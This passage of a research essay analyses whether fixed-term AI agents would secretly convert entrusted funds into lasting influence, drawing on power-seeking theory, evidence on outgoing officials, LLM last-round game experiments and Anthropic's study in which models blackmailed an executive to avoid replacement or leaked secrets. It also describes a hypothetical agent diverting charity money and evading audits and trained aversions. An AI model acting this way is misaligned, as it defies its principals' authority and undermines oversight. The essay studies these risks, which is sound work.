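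By contrast, an agent might divert money from a grants account if it cared only slightly more about malaria than the board does and slightly too little about the board's right to decide. Thorstad's point about scale therefore does little to weaken the fixed-term argument, although it is a good reason not to treat a diverted balance as a small version of a takeover.

Tarsney reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, it can choose from. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the wider position. If the wider position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. "Random" here means that the process generating the goals favours no outcome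 in advance, rules out no goal, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything.

Real choices rarely nest this way. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to pick. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten outcomes, one option lets the agent eliminate an outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the rest at 1 in 12.

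| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Neither option gives more power in a sense that suits both agents, so we cannot say which option either would choose without knowing something about its goals.

The fund agent faces a choice like this on its last day, 31 December. If it has custody of the account that morning, it can choose between the lottery that follows from returning the money and those that follow from converting it. Tarsney's results suggest that it would rather reach that morning with the account than without it, but they don't establish whether it will return or convert the money that afternoon. Once the agent is off, it has no further choices, and a single lottery remains in either case. Neither lottery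 includes the other, so the agent's preference depends on its goal.

This problem matters less for near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can serve almost any goal. Tarsney notes that an agent may still not seek such power if it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up too much in seeking it.

He also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power if nothing is known about an agent's preferences. But developers know more than that about their own systems, and they can try to train in an aversion.

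The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asks what follows from very sparse assumptions. As Thorstad summarises his results, agents are biased by default towards preserving their options, preserving their current goals and leaving less to chance. These biases can conflict for the fund agent. A transfer in March would rule out every other use of the money, so preserving options favours waiting, but leaving less to chance favours moving the money before the board votes on school meals.

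Gallow also distinguishes a bias towards keeping options from a bias towards making it as likely as possible that they remain. An agent could avoid tying up the account without doing anything to guarantee that it will keep the account. He also warns against defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, because its usefulness then follows from the definition. The fixed-term argument would have the same problem if "conversion" meant whatever use of the assets best served the agent after its term, since the agent would then gain from conversion by definition. In the fund model, a conversion can be worth less than an honest return, so the claim that the agent gains from conversion can be refuted.

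### The incentives of one particular agent

Carlsmith groups the conditions for rational power-seeking under agency, motivation and incentives. The agent must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them. It must care about outcomes over a long enough period, and its incentives as a whole must favour trying to gain power. Carlsmith expects the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, to hold by default in future AI agents, but finds the case for the incentive condition much less clear.

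The fund model already includes most of the incentives, and Carlsmith adds an explanation of why they are easy to overlook. In classic arguments about AI risk, the system could often take over the world very easily and by many routes. It would have little need to worry about failure, and if it had an inhibition about one route, it could take another. Even a slight preference for power might then be enough to make it try. When success is less certain, the details of the agent's options and motives matter much more.

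**The chance of success.** A fund agent with sole signing authority resembles Carlsmith's extreme case on a tiny scale. A transfer within its limits will probably go through, and it could also sign contracts, lobby ministries or leave notes for later systems. A charity that allows all this is relying on the agent's goals to keep it from using these options to extend its influence past its term.

The variety of routes also affects how well a trained aversion works. Suppose returning the money is worth R = 1 and there are no penalties. If a transfer is worth 2.5, has a 20% chance of detection and triggers an aversion of 1.5, its net value is 0.8 × 2.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent prefers to return the money. A lobbying campaign that uses the same money might be worth only 1.8, but with a 10% chance of detection and an aversion of 0.3, its net value is 0.9 × 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.32, so the agent chooses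 it. Training that targeted only unauthorised transfers would have changed how the agent converts the money into influence without preventing the conversion.

AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Carlsmith thinks it may not be so hard in practice if developers have good control over an agent's inhibitions, because they could then block a long list of neighbors, such as lying, manipulating people and doing anything the principal wouldn't approve of. The last item is especially important here, since most forms of conversion involve neither lying nor hacking.

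**The value of success.** *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* emphasises that an agent has to consider what kind of success it can get. Someone might want to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no interest in one they could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Similarly, money at the foundation is worth 2.5 only if the foundation can use it normally. If the transfer caused a scandal that halved its value, an undetected conversion would be worth 1.25, and an aversion of only 0.3 would make it worse than returning the money.

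**The value of the best cooperative option.** Besides secretly moving the money or silently handing it back, the agent could ask the board to give the balance to the foundation. If the board would agree half the time, asking is worth 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75, compared with 1 for silently handing the money back. With no penalty or aversion, the charity then needs only a 30% detection rate to deter a secret transfer, instead of 60%. This assumes that the agent hands the money back if the board refuses, perhaps because the request has put the board on its guard. A board that considered such requests seriously could therefore reduce the incentive for conversion without giving up its right to refuse.

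In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, too, agents trade and cooperate as long as that gains them more than taking resources by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that this could fail if a machine became much more powerful than humanity. The agent in charge of a grants account doesn't have that much power, and it may gain quite a lot from a fair hearing from the board.

### Which steps the theorems establish

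The proven part of the fixed-term argument is conditional. If an agent maximises a score for the final state of the world, must halt at a known step and could still improve that score with an unspent asset, it will use the asset before it halts. Whether it uses the asset to gain influence that outlasts its term depends on the score. If returning the asset honestly scores highest, the agent will return it.

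Conversion would plausibly often score higher if nothing counted against it, because goals such as preventing malaria have no natural end date, money and contracts outlast the agent that arranged them, and principals change their minds. But these are facts about particular assignments and don't follow from any theorem.

Turner and colleagues count possible rewards, and Tarsney considers random agents, because they want results that don't depend on knowing the agent's goal. Actual agents get their goals from instructions and training. To learn how much a trained model cares about events after its term, and how strongly it objects to conversion that nobody would detect, we have to watch what agents do when they know their term is about to end. AI systems have only recently been in that position, whereas politicians have been leaving office on known dates for centuries.

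## Outgoing governments and officials who cannot be re-elected

An elected government resembles the charity's agent in some ways. It holds public money and the power to tax, borrow and make rules on behalf of its principal, the electorate, and it often knows when its term will end. Its goals are usually open-ended, since a party that wants lower public spending also wants it after the next election. Economists have studied how governments bind their successors, and also how much officials steal once voters can no longer punish them. Research on these two questions tests different premises of the fixed-term argument.

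### Debt as a way to bind a successor

*Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) analyses a conservative government that knows its successor will favour higher public spending. The conservatives will have no vote on later budgets, but they decide how much debt their successor inherits, and the successor has to repay it out of taxes that could have paid for services.

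A two-year example with invented figures shows the reasoning. The conservatives govern in year 1 and want to spend 20 a year, while their opponents would spend 30. Suppose the opponents would cover half of any inherited debt by raising taxes and half by cutting spending, and that the debt carries no interest. Suppose also that the economic harm from taxes grows with the square of the amount raised, so uneven taxes do more harm than steady ones.

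| Conservatives' choice | Taxes, years 1 and 2 | Spending, years 1 and 2 | Harm from taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in office, borrow nothing | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 800 |
| Stay in office, borrow 10 | 10, 30 | 20, 20 | 1,000 |
| Lose office, borrow nothing | 20, 30 | 20, 30 | 1,300 |
| Lose office, borrow 10 | 10, 35 | 20, 25 | 1,325 |

If the conservatives expect to stay, borrowing does extra harm and gains them nothing, because they would spend 20 in year 2 anyway. If they expect to lose, the same loan adds only 25 to the harm and cuts their opponents' spending by 5. They will take it if they care enough about the level of spending compared with the harm from uneven taxes. Persson and Svensson call a government "stubborn" if it cares a lot about the level. They show that a conservative government that is more stubborn than its successor borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in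 power.

A left-wing government that expects to lose to conservatives has the opposite incentive. It can raise taxes, pay off debt and leave a surplus that encourages its successor to spend. Similarly, the charity's agent might hold back grants that clinics needed in the autumn if it expected a generous balance to keep the board interested in malaria. A large balance on 31 December would therefore not prove that the agent had no plans for the following year.

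*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) reaches a different prediction by assuming that parties disagree about what to spend money on. For example, a government that wants defence and expects a successor that wants welfare can borrow for defence now, because the repayments will mostly come out of welfare. Its opponents, if in office, would borrow for welfare for the same reason, so both sides borrow too much. In both models, the effect grows with the disagreement between the parties and with the chance of losing office.

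Government debt outlasts the government that took it on because lenders have a legal right to repayment, whoever is in power. A government that borrows to limit its successor's choices has the motive that the fixed-term argument attributes to the AI agent, although borrowing usually isn't conversion in the strict sense, since the law allows governments to borrow.

### Testing the theory in Swedish municipalities

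In *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, Pettersson Lidbom (2000) knew of four earlier tests, none of which had found systematic evidence of strategic borrowing. He was not very surprised, because the United States had held too few federal elections for a good statistical test, and the institutions of rich countries may differ too much for a comparison between them. He instead studied 277 Swedish municipalities, which worked under the same rules and all voted every three years. Seven elections between 1976 and 1994 provided 1,939 observations.

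It was hard to measure how likely a government thought it was to lose. Pettersson Lidbom first used whether it actually lost, which is crude because some defeats come as a surprise. He then estimated the risk from how often power had changed hands in each municipality. Power had never changed hands in 117 of them and had changed at least three times in 90.

With the second measure, right-wing governments that were certain to lose had 15% more debt than those certain to stay, while left-wing governments had 11% less. This supports Persson and Svensson's model and contradicts Alesina and Tabellini's, in which both sides should borrow more.

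The right-wing figure depends heavily on the method. It is 1,654 kronor per resident with the second measure but 577 with the first, compared with average debt of about 11,200. The left-wing figure is similar with both. The second measure assumes that municipalities where power often changes hands don't differ in some other way that affects debt. To check this, Pettersson Lidbom cites a companion analysis of changes over time within each municipality. It found that debt rose 12% in election years under right-wing governments that went on to lose, compared with 6% under those that won. Under left-wing governments, debt rose 1.5% when they went on to lose and 7.2% when they won.

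The evidence comes from one country, but it suggests that office-holders who expect their custody to end can change what they leave behind, in a direction that depends on their goals. The effect is fairly small. Even certain defeat changed a Swedish municipality's debt by only about an eighth, whereas the agent in the fund model converts either everything or nothing. One reason could be that each extra krona of debt costs a government more than the last, as in the tax example. A fund agent might also stop partway if its transfers became harder to justify as they grew.

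### Brazilian mayors in their last term

Evidence on the last-period problem comes from Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) compared first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who could not.

In their model, a corrupt mayor gets an opportunity to steal an amount r in his first term. He passes it up only if

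r ≤ δ(μ + E)

where μ is the average amount he could steal in a second term, E is the value he places on holding office, and δ discounts the future. In his second term he has no re-election to protect, so he takes whatever is on offer. The prospect of stealing later is thus part of what keeps him honest now, just as the fund agent behaves well in March to protect its chance in December.

The data came from a federal anti-corruption programme that began in May 2003. A public lottery, drawn together with the national lottery, selected municipalities for audit. Ten to fifteen auditors then spent about a week in each one, checking accounts and inspecting public works. In Itapetinga, for example, they found that the municipality had advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid belonged to the mayor's brother.

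Ferraz and Finan used audits of 476 municipalities, 270 with first-term mayors, who could be re-elected, and 206 with second-term mayors, who could not. They counted procurement fraud, diverted funds and inflated invoices as corruption. Corruption affected 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. They describe this as 27% less misuse by mayors who could be re-elected, or about $55,000 less per municipality. In an earlier version of the study, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (2007), they estimated that the misused share was 57% higher under mayors in their final term. The comparable figure in the published version is about 37%.

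The lottery decided which towns the auditors visited, but it did not decide which mayors were in their second term. Second-term mayors might govern different kinds of places, be better politicians or have had more time to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore made several narrower comparisons:

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | Gap in misused share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
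| All mayors, no adjustments | | 1.9 |
| All mayors, adjusted for the characteristics of mayors and towns | Known differences | 2.7 |
| Towns where the incumbent narrowly won or lost in 2000 | Hidden differences between towns | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| Second-term mayors and first-term mayors who later won re-election | Political skill | 4.0 |
| Second-term mayors and first-term mayors who had been mayor before | Experience | 3.8 |
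| The same, but including former local legislators | More recent experience | 2.7 |

Second-term mayors misused more in every comparison, although the last figure and the lowest of the close-election figures are too imprecise to rule out chance. The gap was no larger in election-year audits, when a clean report would have helped first-term mayors most. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that first-term mayors were more likely to bribe the auditors. Second-term mayors are also unlikely to have been more careless about hiding their thefts, because nobody had expected the audits, which covered past spending.

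Two other results suggest that the prospect of re-election was the reason. First-term and second-term mayors committed about the same number of administrative violations, which voters rarely notice or care about. First-term mayors also worked harder for their towns as the election approached, and in 2004 they were 14 percentage points more likely than second-term mayors to obtain a federal grant for public works. So the end of a career in office seems to reduce effort as well as honesty, much as the fund model suggested for an agent with a term-bound goal.

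The gap was nearly 10 points in towns without a local radio station or newspaper and only 1.4 points in towns with one. It was about 1.2 points in towns with a judge and 4.9 elsewhere. A court can still punish a mayor after he leaves office, so this is roughly what we would expect if lasting penalties reduce the last-period problem. But the difference between towns with and without a judge is only weakly significant. Courts and media may also narrow the gap by exposing corrupt mayors before they can win a second term.

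The Brazilian results all concern private gain. The mayor of Itapetinga could profit from the town's school lunches without caring who would run it after him. The results therefore support the claim that penalties weaken near the end of a term, but they can't show that officials use their last months to gain lasting influence, as some of the Swedish governments appear to have done. Most of the misuse also had nothing to do with the end of a term, because about three quarters of it would have remained if second-term mayors had behaved like first-term ones.

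### What random audits changed

The Brazilian programme continued for years, and its lottery sometimes picked the same municipality twice. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, therefore compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Because the lottery chose both groups, this comparison is much closer to an experiment than the one between first-term and second-term mayors.

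An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8%. It also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police operation or the conviction of a mayor, by 20%. That increase was small in absolute terms, at half a percentage point on a base of 2.6% in the working paper version, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016).

A past audit did not raise a municipality's chance of being audited again, which averaged only about 1.3% in any one lottery. Avis and colleagues think being audited changed what mayors believed about their chances of getting caught and punished. This would also explain why news of audits had an effect in other towns. In towns with a local AM radio station, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality went with a 7.5% fall in corruption.

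Fixed terms make it important to know whether audits deter officials who can't run again. Avis and colleagues studied mayors who were audited more than once in the same term. Corruption fell by 12.7% in this group, and they found no sign that the effect differed for second-term mayors, who can't run again, though their estimate of the difference is imprecise. In the working paper's statistical model, 94% of the overall reduction comes from consequences other than losing an election, mainly legal punishment and damage to reputation. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it is consistent with the direct comparison of first- and second-term mayors.

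Avis and colleagues looked for signs that mayors had also learned to hide corruption better, and found no shift between types of corruption or areas of spending. An AI agent that kept records of earlier audits might be better than mayors at learning to avoid them, in which case the mayors' experience would be a poor guide to its behavior.

An 8% reduction is modest for a programme that sent teams of auditors around the country. It still shows that monitoring can affect officials whom voters can no longer remove, provided it leads to consequences after they leave office.

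### Late rules and a review that outlasts the government

An outgoing US administration can also bind its successor through regulation. Federal agencies often issue a burst of "midnight rules" in a president's last months. Once a rule is in force, a new administration usually needs a long public process to repeal it, and opponents may challenge the repeal in court.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quicker way to overturn a rule. It requires only a simple majority in both houses, with no filibuster in the Senate, and the president's signature. Under the Act's look-back provision, if an agency submits a rule to Congress in roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets a new period to review it. Congress can therefore still overturn a rule from an administration's final months after that administration has left office.

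Congress first used the Act successfully in 2001, to overturn a workplace ergonomics rule that the Clinton administration had issued the previous November. It overturned 16 rules in 2017 and 2018 and three in 2021. In the first half of 2025 it overturned another 16, most of them from the last months of the Biden administration.

A review window that extends past the end date addresses the last-period problem because it works even when the outgoing administration has nothing left to lose. The new Congress removes the rule itself, and with it the influence the administration hoped to leave behind. Congress doesn't have to prove misconduct to do this. Not needing proof would also help the charity, because its agent's December transfer might look like an ordinary grant. The charity could keep every payment from the final quarter provisional until the end of February and let the board cancel any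 of them by a simple vote.

However, the possibility of reversal may not deter late action. In the fund model, an agent with nothing to lose will convert for any chance of success, and administrations have continued to issue late rules despite the Act. But the Act also bars an agency from reissuing a rule that Congress has overturned in substantially the same form, unless a new law allows it. Issuing a late rule therefore risks making the policy harder for a later, friendlier government to adopt, which can still matter to an outgoing administration that cares about the policy. The charity could copy this penalty by barring a foundation from receiving grants for several years if the board cancels a payment to it, although that might punish a foundation that had done nothing wrong.

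The look-back also works only if the successor is willing and able to use it. Each time Congress has used the Act against late rules, the presidency had recently changed parties and the new president's party controlled both houses. Even under those conditions, Congress may not act. In 2009, it overturned none of the Bush administration's late rules.

Finally, a known cutoff encourages people to act before it. In the spring of 2024, agencies hurried to finish major rules before the look-back was likely to begin. An agent could avoid the charity's three-month window just as easily by acting before it opens. In the fund model, the agent loses less than 0.03 per unit of money by converting at the end of September instead of the end of December. For a twelve-month term, the board would do better to make all of the year's large payments reviewable, but grantees would then have to wait much longer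 before they could safely spend them.

### Where the comparison with officials breaks down

After leaving office, politicians may want another job, the respect of their neighbours or a chance to return, and they can go to prison. Even among Brazil's second-term mayors, 12% won the office again in 2008 and about 9% ran for a higher one. A political party also has to contest elections after one of its leaders retires, so it has reason to restrain a departing leader who might embarrass it.

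The charity's agent may have none of these ties. If the Brazilian audits worked mainly through consequences other than losing votes, as Avis and colleagues conclude, copying the audits without those consequences may achieve little.

On the other hand, a mayor can spend stolen money on himself and his family for the rest of his life. An agent that the charity switches off on 31 December needs some other reason to convert assets, such as a goal that continues past that date or concern for a successor. Mayors have a stronger private motive than AI agents but also more to fear, so we can't use the gap between first-term and second-term mayors to estimate how often AI agents would convert money.

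A successor with the same instruction could matter to the agent as a party matters to a departing politician. The agent may behave well for its successor's sake, much as a loyal politician avoids harming the party, but it may also leave the successor money or contacts that the board never approved. Politicians also leave their successors advantages, and voters usually accept this as part of normal competition between parties, but the charity never authorized its agent to compete with the board.

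Officials and AI agents also differ in how directly researchers can test the effect of a fixed term. Ferraz and Finan needed several indirect comparisons because they couldn't observe the same mayor in the same town both with and without the chance of re-election. With a language model, researchers can repeat the same task many times and change only what the model is told about when its term will end.

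## Language models in games with an announced last round

A repeated game is a simple way to run such a test. In each round, two or more players choose between helping each other and helping themselves, and the researchers announce in advance which round is the last.

### Backward induction over ten rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested models on games including the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting in any single round, whatever the other player does.

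In a ten-round game, a player might cooperate in round 3 to avoid retaliation in round 4. But no round follows round 10, so both players should defect in it. Cooperating in round 9 can't change that, so they should defect in round 9 too, and so on back to round 1, as with the chain store and its markets. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*.

The argument assumes that each player expects the other to reason the same way, but some opponents don't reason that way. Against one that plays tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. That earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout. According to the research Affonso cites, people also depart from the theory, typically still cooperating 10% to 20% of the time in the final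 round.

### What 25 models did in round ten

Affonso ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Ten of the games concerned cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and these produced 7,668 ten-round sequences. The prompts stated the number of rounds. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
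| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. This is unlikely to be chance, because even with a true cooperation rate of 5%, 61 independent sequences would have produced no cooperation only about 4% of the time. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also changed. It often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, but turned to strategy and defection in round 10. Affonso interprets this behavior as building a good reputation and then exploiting it. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting also earns the most against tit-for-tat.

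GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round, so its low cooperation rate in round 10 isn't evidence of an end effect. The change from round 9 to round 10 is a better measure of an end effect than the rate in round 10.

On that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 showed no end effect. Its 57% cooperation rate in round 10 is not directly comparable with the human 10% to 20%, because the nine most advanced models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat or one that always defects. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If it kept to those rates in round 10, and about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, it would have cooperated 57% of the time. So the figure is what we would expect from a model that mostly copies its opponent's last move and ignores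 the approaching end.

The samples are also small. Affonso ran each of these nine models once for each combination of game and opponent, which gave 56 to 90 sequences per model. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval in round 10 runs from roughly 45% to 68%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish it from Gemini 3 Pro but not to rank it against Sonnet 4.6.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But Affonso also cautions that the models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction to these choices, which the experiment can't rule out. The difference would matter to the charity. A model that values cooperation for its own sake may have something like a trained aversion to misconduct, but if the model just hasn't applied backward induction, the charity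 has less reassurance, because the model's successor might apply it.

A model's successor can behave very differently. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by 29 percentage points in the last round, while Sonnet 4.6's didn't fall at all. A charity that tested one version of an agent would have to test the next one too.

### Models that ignore the last round

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found almost no last-round effect in a different game. Four copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one cost the player a net 0.6 tokens but earned the group as a whole a net 0.6.

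People who played this game in an earlier experiment cut their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. Teo's Qwen 2.5 models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Their average contributions rose slightly at every size. Even when the prompt added that this was the final round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

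The largest model did respond to whether the game had a fixed end, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game lasted exactly ten rounds. Teo concludes that the model recognises a type of game and applies a standard response, without working out what its position in the game implies. A fund agent that behaved this way might be less cooperative all year because it has a fixed term, and do nothing unusual in December.

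Two features of the prompts make me less confident in the result. The neutral wording doesn't tell the model to maximize its earnings, so contributing in the last round may be consistent with its goals. The sample prompt that announces the final round of a ten-round game also shows a history of only two rounds. If Teo used that history in the test, the model had good reason not to rely on the announcement.

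### Concern for the other player near the end

Google's Gemini Pro behaved very differently in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026). Two agents acted as firms that each chose how much to produce, and higher output lowered the price for both. If each firm pursued only its own profit, both would produce 5 units and earn 25 each, but they would earn about 28 each if both limited output to 3.75 units.

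The researchers used these choices to calculate how much weight an agent seemed to give to the other firm's profit, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as its own. The weight rose from 0 in round 1 to 1 in round 5. It was down to 0.6 in round 9 and 0 in the last round, and the agents explicitly considered how many rounds remained in their written reasoning.

Yao and colleagues describe this as a steady decline in altruism as the end approaches. But their equation makes the weight proportional to the share of rounds remaining, which would put it at no more than 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9. The values they report seem to fall later and more steeply, closer to what Affonso found. They also don't say how many times they ran the game. They used a Gemini model, and that family showed the sharpest drop in Affonso's study, so their results help to confirm that Gemini models respond to the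 end but don't show that other models do.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also reports that cooperation among three agents fell sharply in the final rounds of a ten-round game. Cooperation can last when models don't know that the end is coming. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15 of a fifteen-round prisoner's dilemma whose length was hidden from the players. The players could also send each other messages, which may have helped.

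### How far capability explains the difference

Teo attributes the difference between the two sets of results to capability. The models that defected in Affonso's last round are more advanced than any in the Qwen 2.5 test, and backward induction may appear only above a certain scale. This is plausible because a model has to notice that the last round is different before it can take advantage of it.

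But capability doesn't fully explain the results. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the most advanced models in Affonso's study, and its cooperation didn't fall. Some small models do react to an announced end. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters identical records of past play and changed only the instructions about the future. The models' choices depended on whether those instructions described a final round or possible further rounds.

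A model may also identify the strategy with the higher expected payoff and not follow it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents pay into a pool to avoid a shared catastrophe, and varied the probability of the catastrophe. Several models could identify the better strategy at each level of risk, but their contributions barely changed. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero and paying in could only cost them money. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced these contributions in most of them.

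I think the evidence better fits a combined explanation, in which capability affects whether a model can see that the last round removes the threat of retaliation, while training and instructions affect what it does with that knowledge. If so, more capable agents will satisfy the fourth premise of the fixed-term argument more often, and it will matter more whether their training has given them a reason not to use their term to gain influence that outlasts it.

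### What a last round can't show

In all these games, points stop counting when the game ends, so a player that tries to maximise its points has a term-bound goal. The games test the last-period problem, which is whether behaviour changes once nobody can punish it. They do not test conversion, because nothing in them lasts past the final round.

In a fishing game in *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents share a stock of fish for a known number of rounds. Their best plan is to exhaust the stock at the end, because any leftover fish are worthless to them. The malaria agent has the opposite reason to act in December, because what it leaves behind matters a lot for its goal.

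Good behaviour in the last round could therefore be misleading. A model that cooperates in round 10 out of concern for the other player might also move the charity's money out of concern for malaria patients, while one that defects might return the money without complaint because it doesn't care what happens next year. The players in these games also aren't entrusted with anything on someone else's behalf, so the results can't show how much weight a model gives to a principal's right to decide.

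The games are more useful for studying penalties. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proves that a deposit can sustain cooperation up to a known end if the game is long enough for players to build up a large enough stake. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, so a player who would lose a deposit of more than 2 points by defecting has no reason to do so in round 10. The charity could copy this by promising an extra donation to malaria work in February if the previous year's accounts are clean. In the fund model, losing the donation would add to the penalty F, which would no longer fall to zero on the last day, although the charity would still have to detect the transfer.

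### A direct test of the fixed-term effect

A direct test would give the same agent the same simulated budget and the same instruction to reduce malaria, and vary the end date and the persistence of its effects independently. Half of the runs would tell the agent that its custody ends on 31 December, and the other half that it continues. Within each half, some runs would make transfers to the malaria foundation permanent, while in the others the bank would reverse them all at midnight on 31 December. Every agent would know that the board had not authorised such transfers, and would have the same opportunity to make one on the last day. The fund model gives the following gains from converting a unit instead of keeping or returning it, with R = 1 and no detection, penalty or trained aversion:

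| | Transfers last | Bank reverses transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Custody ends | +1.5 | 0 |
| Custody continues | −0.5 | 0 |

Only the combination of an end date and lasting transfers gives the agent a reason to convert. If agents made more transfers near an end date whether or not the transfers lasted, that would be a general decline in good behaviour, as in the games. If they made more lasting transfers whether or not their custody was ending, they might just prefer the foundation. The fixed-term effect is the extra increase when both conditions hold. Further runs could ask for the fewest malaria cases by 31 December. If the open-ended goal causes the effect, this change should remove it.

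*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares models that know the exact length of a prisoner's dilemma with models that expect it to continue with some probability. Such a comparison isolates the effect of a known ending only if nothing else changes. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that models behaved very differently in simulated nuclear crises with and without deadlines, but the two groups of games also used different crises, so the deadline may not have been the only cause.

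The test would need far more runs than Affonso had for each advanced model. Suppose agents convert in 20% of runs when both conditions hold and in 10% of runs otherwise. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 340 runs in each of the four cells, or 1,360 in total. Affonso paid about $0.15 per trial for Opus 4.6. A simulated year of managing a fund would take much longer than a ten-round game, but even at a hundred times that price, the experiment would cost only about $21,000.

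## Email agents told they will be replaced, and the training that followed

Some older experiments come fairly close to that test because they gave agents a goal and told some of them they would soon be replaced. In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of *agentic misalignment*, its term for harmful actions that a model chooses independently and deliberately. The study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Newer models have since replaced them, so the rates are now historical, but later research on training such behaviour away started from those rates.

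### The simulated company

Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email. Alex could read every message and send its own without anyone's approval. Anthropic varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's direction. In the replacement scenarios, emails announced that a new system would take over from Alex later that day. In the goal-conflict scenarios, Alex's instructions told it to serve American interests, while the company's new leadership was moving towards a more global outlook. The instructions set no end date for this goal.

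Alex also had an opportunity to do harm. In the blackmail scenario, it learned that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of replacing it, was having an affair. In the leak scenario, the company was a military contractor, and someone claiming to work for a rival firm that shared Alex's goals asked for confidential blueprints.

When Anthropic combined replacement with a goal conflict, the new system's goal was the opposite of Alex's. In the runs with replacement alone, Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails described the new system as having the same priorities and performing better. In the runs with a goal conflict alone, the emails guaranteed that Alex would stay and made clear that a leak would not increase its influence in the company. Anthropic ran each model 100 times per condition.

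| Model | Both factors: blackmail | Replacement alone: blackmail | Goal conflict alone: leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
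| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither factor present, the models misbehaved only once, when Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents in one of its 100 runs.

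### Acts that cancel the end date and acts that outlast it

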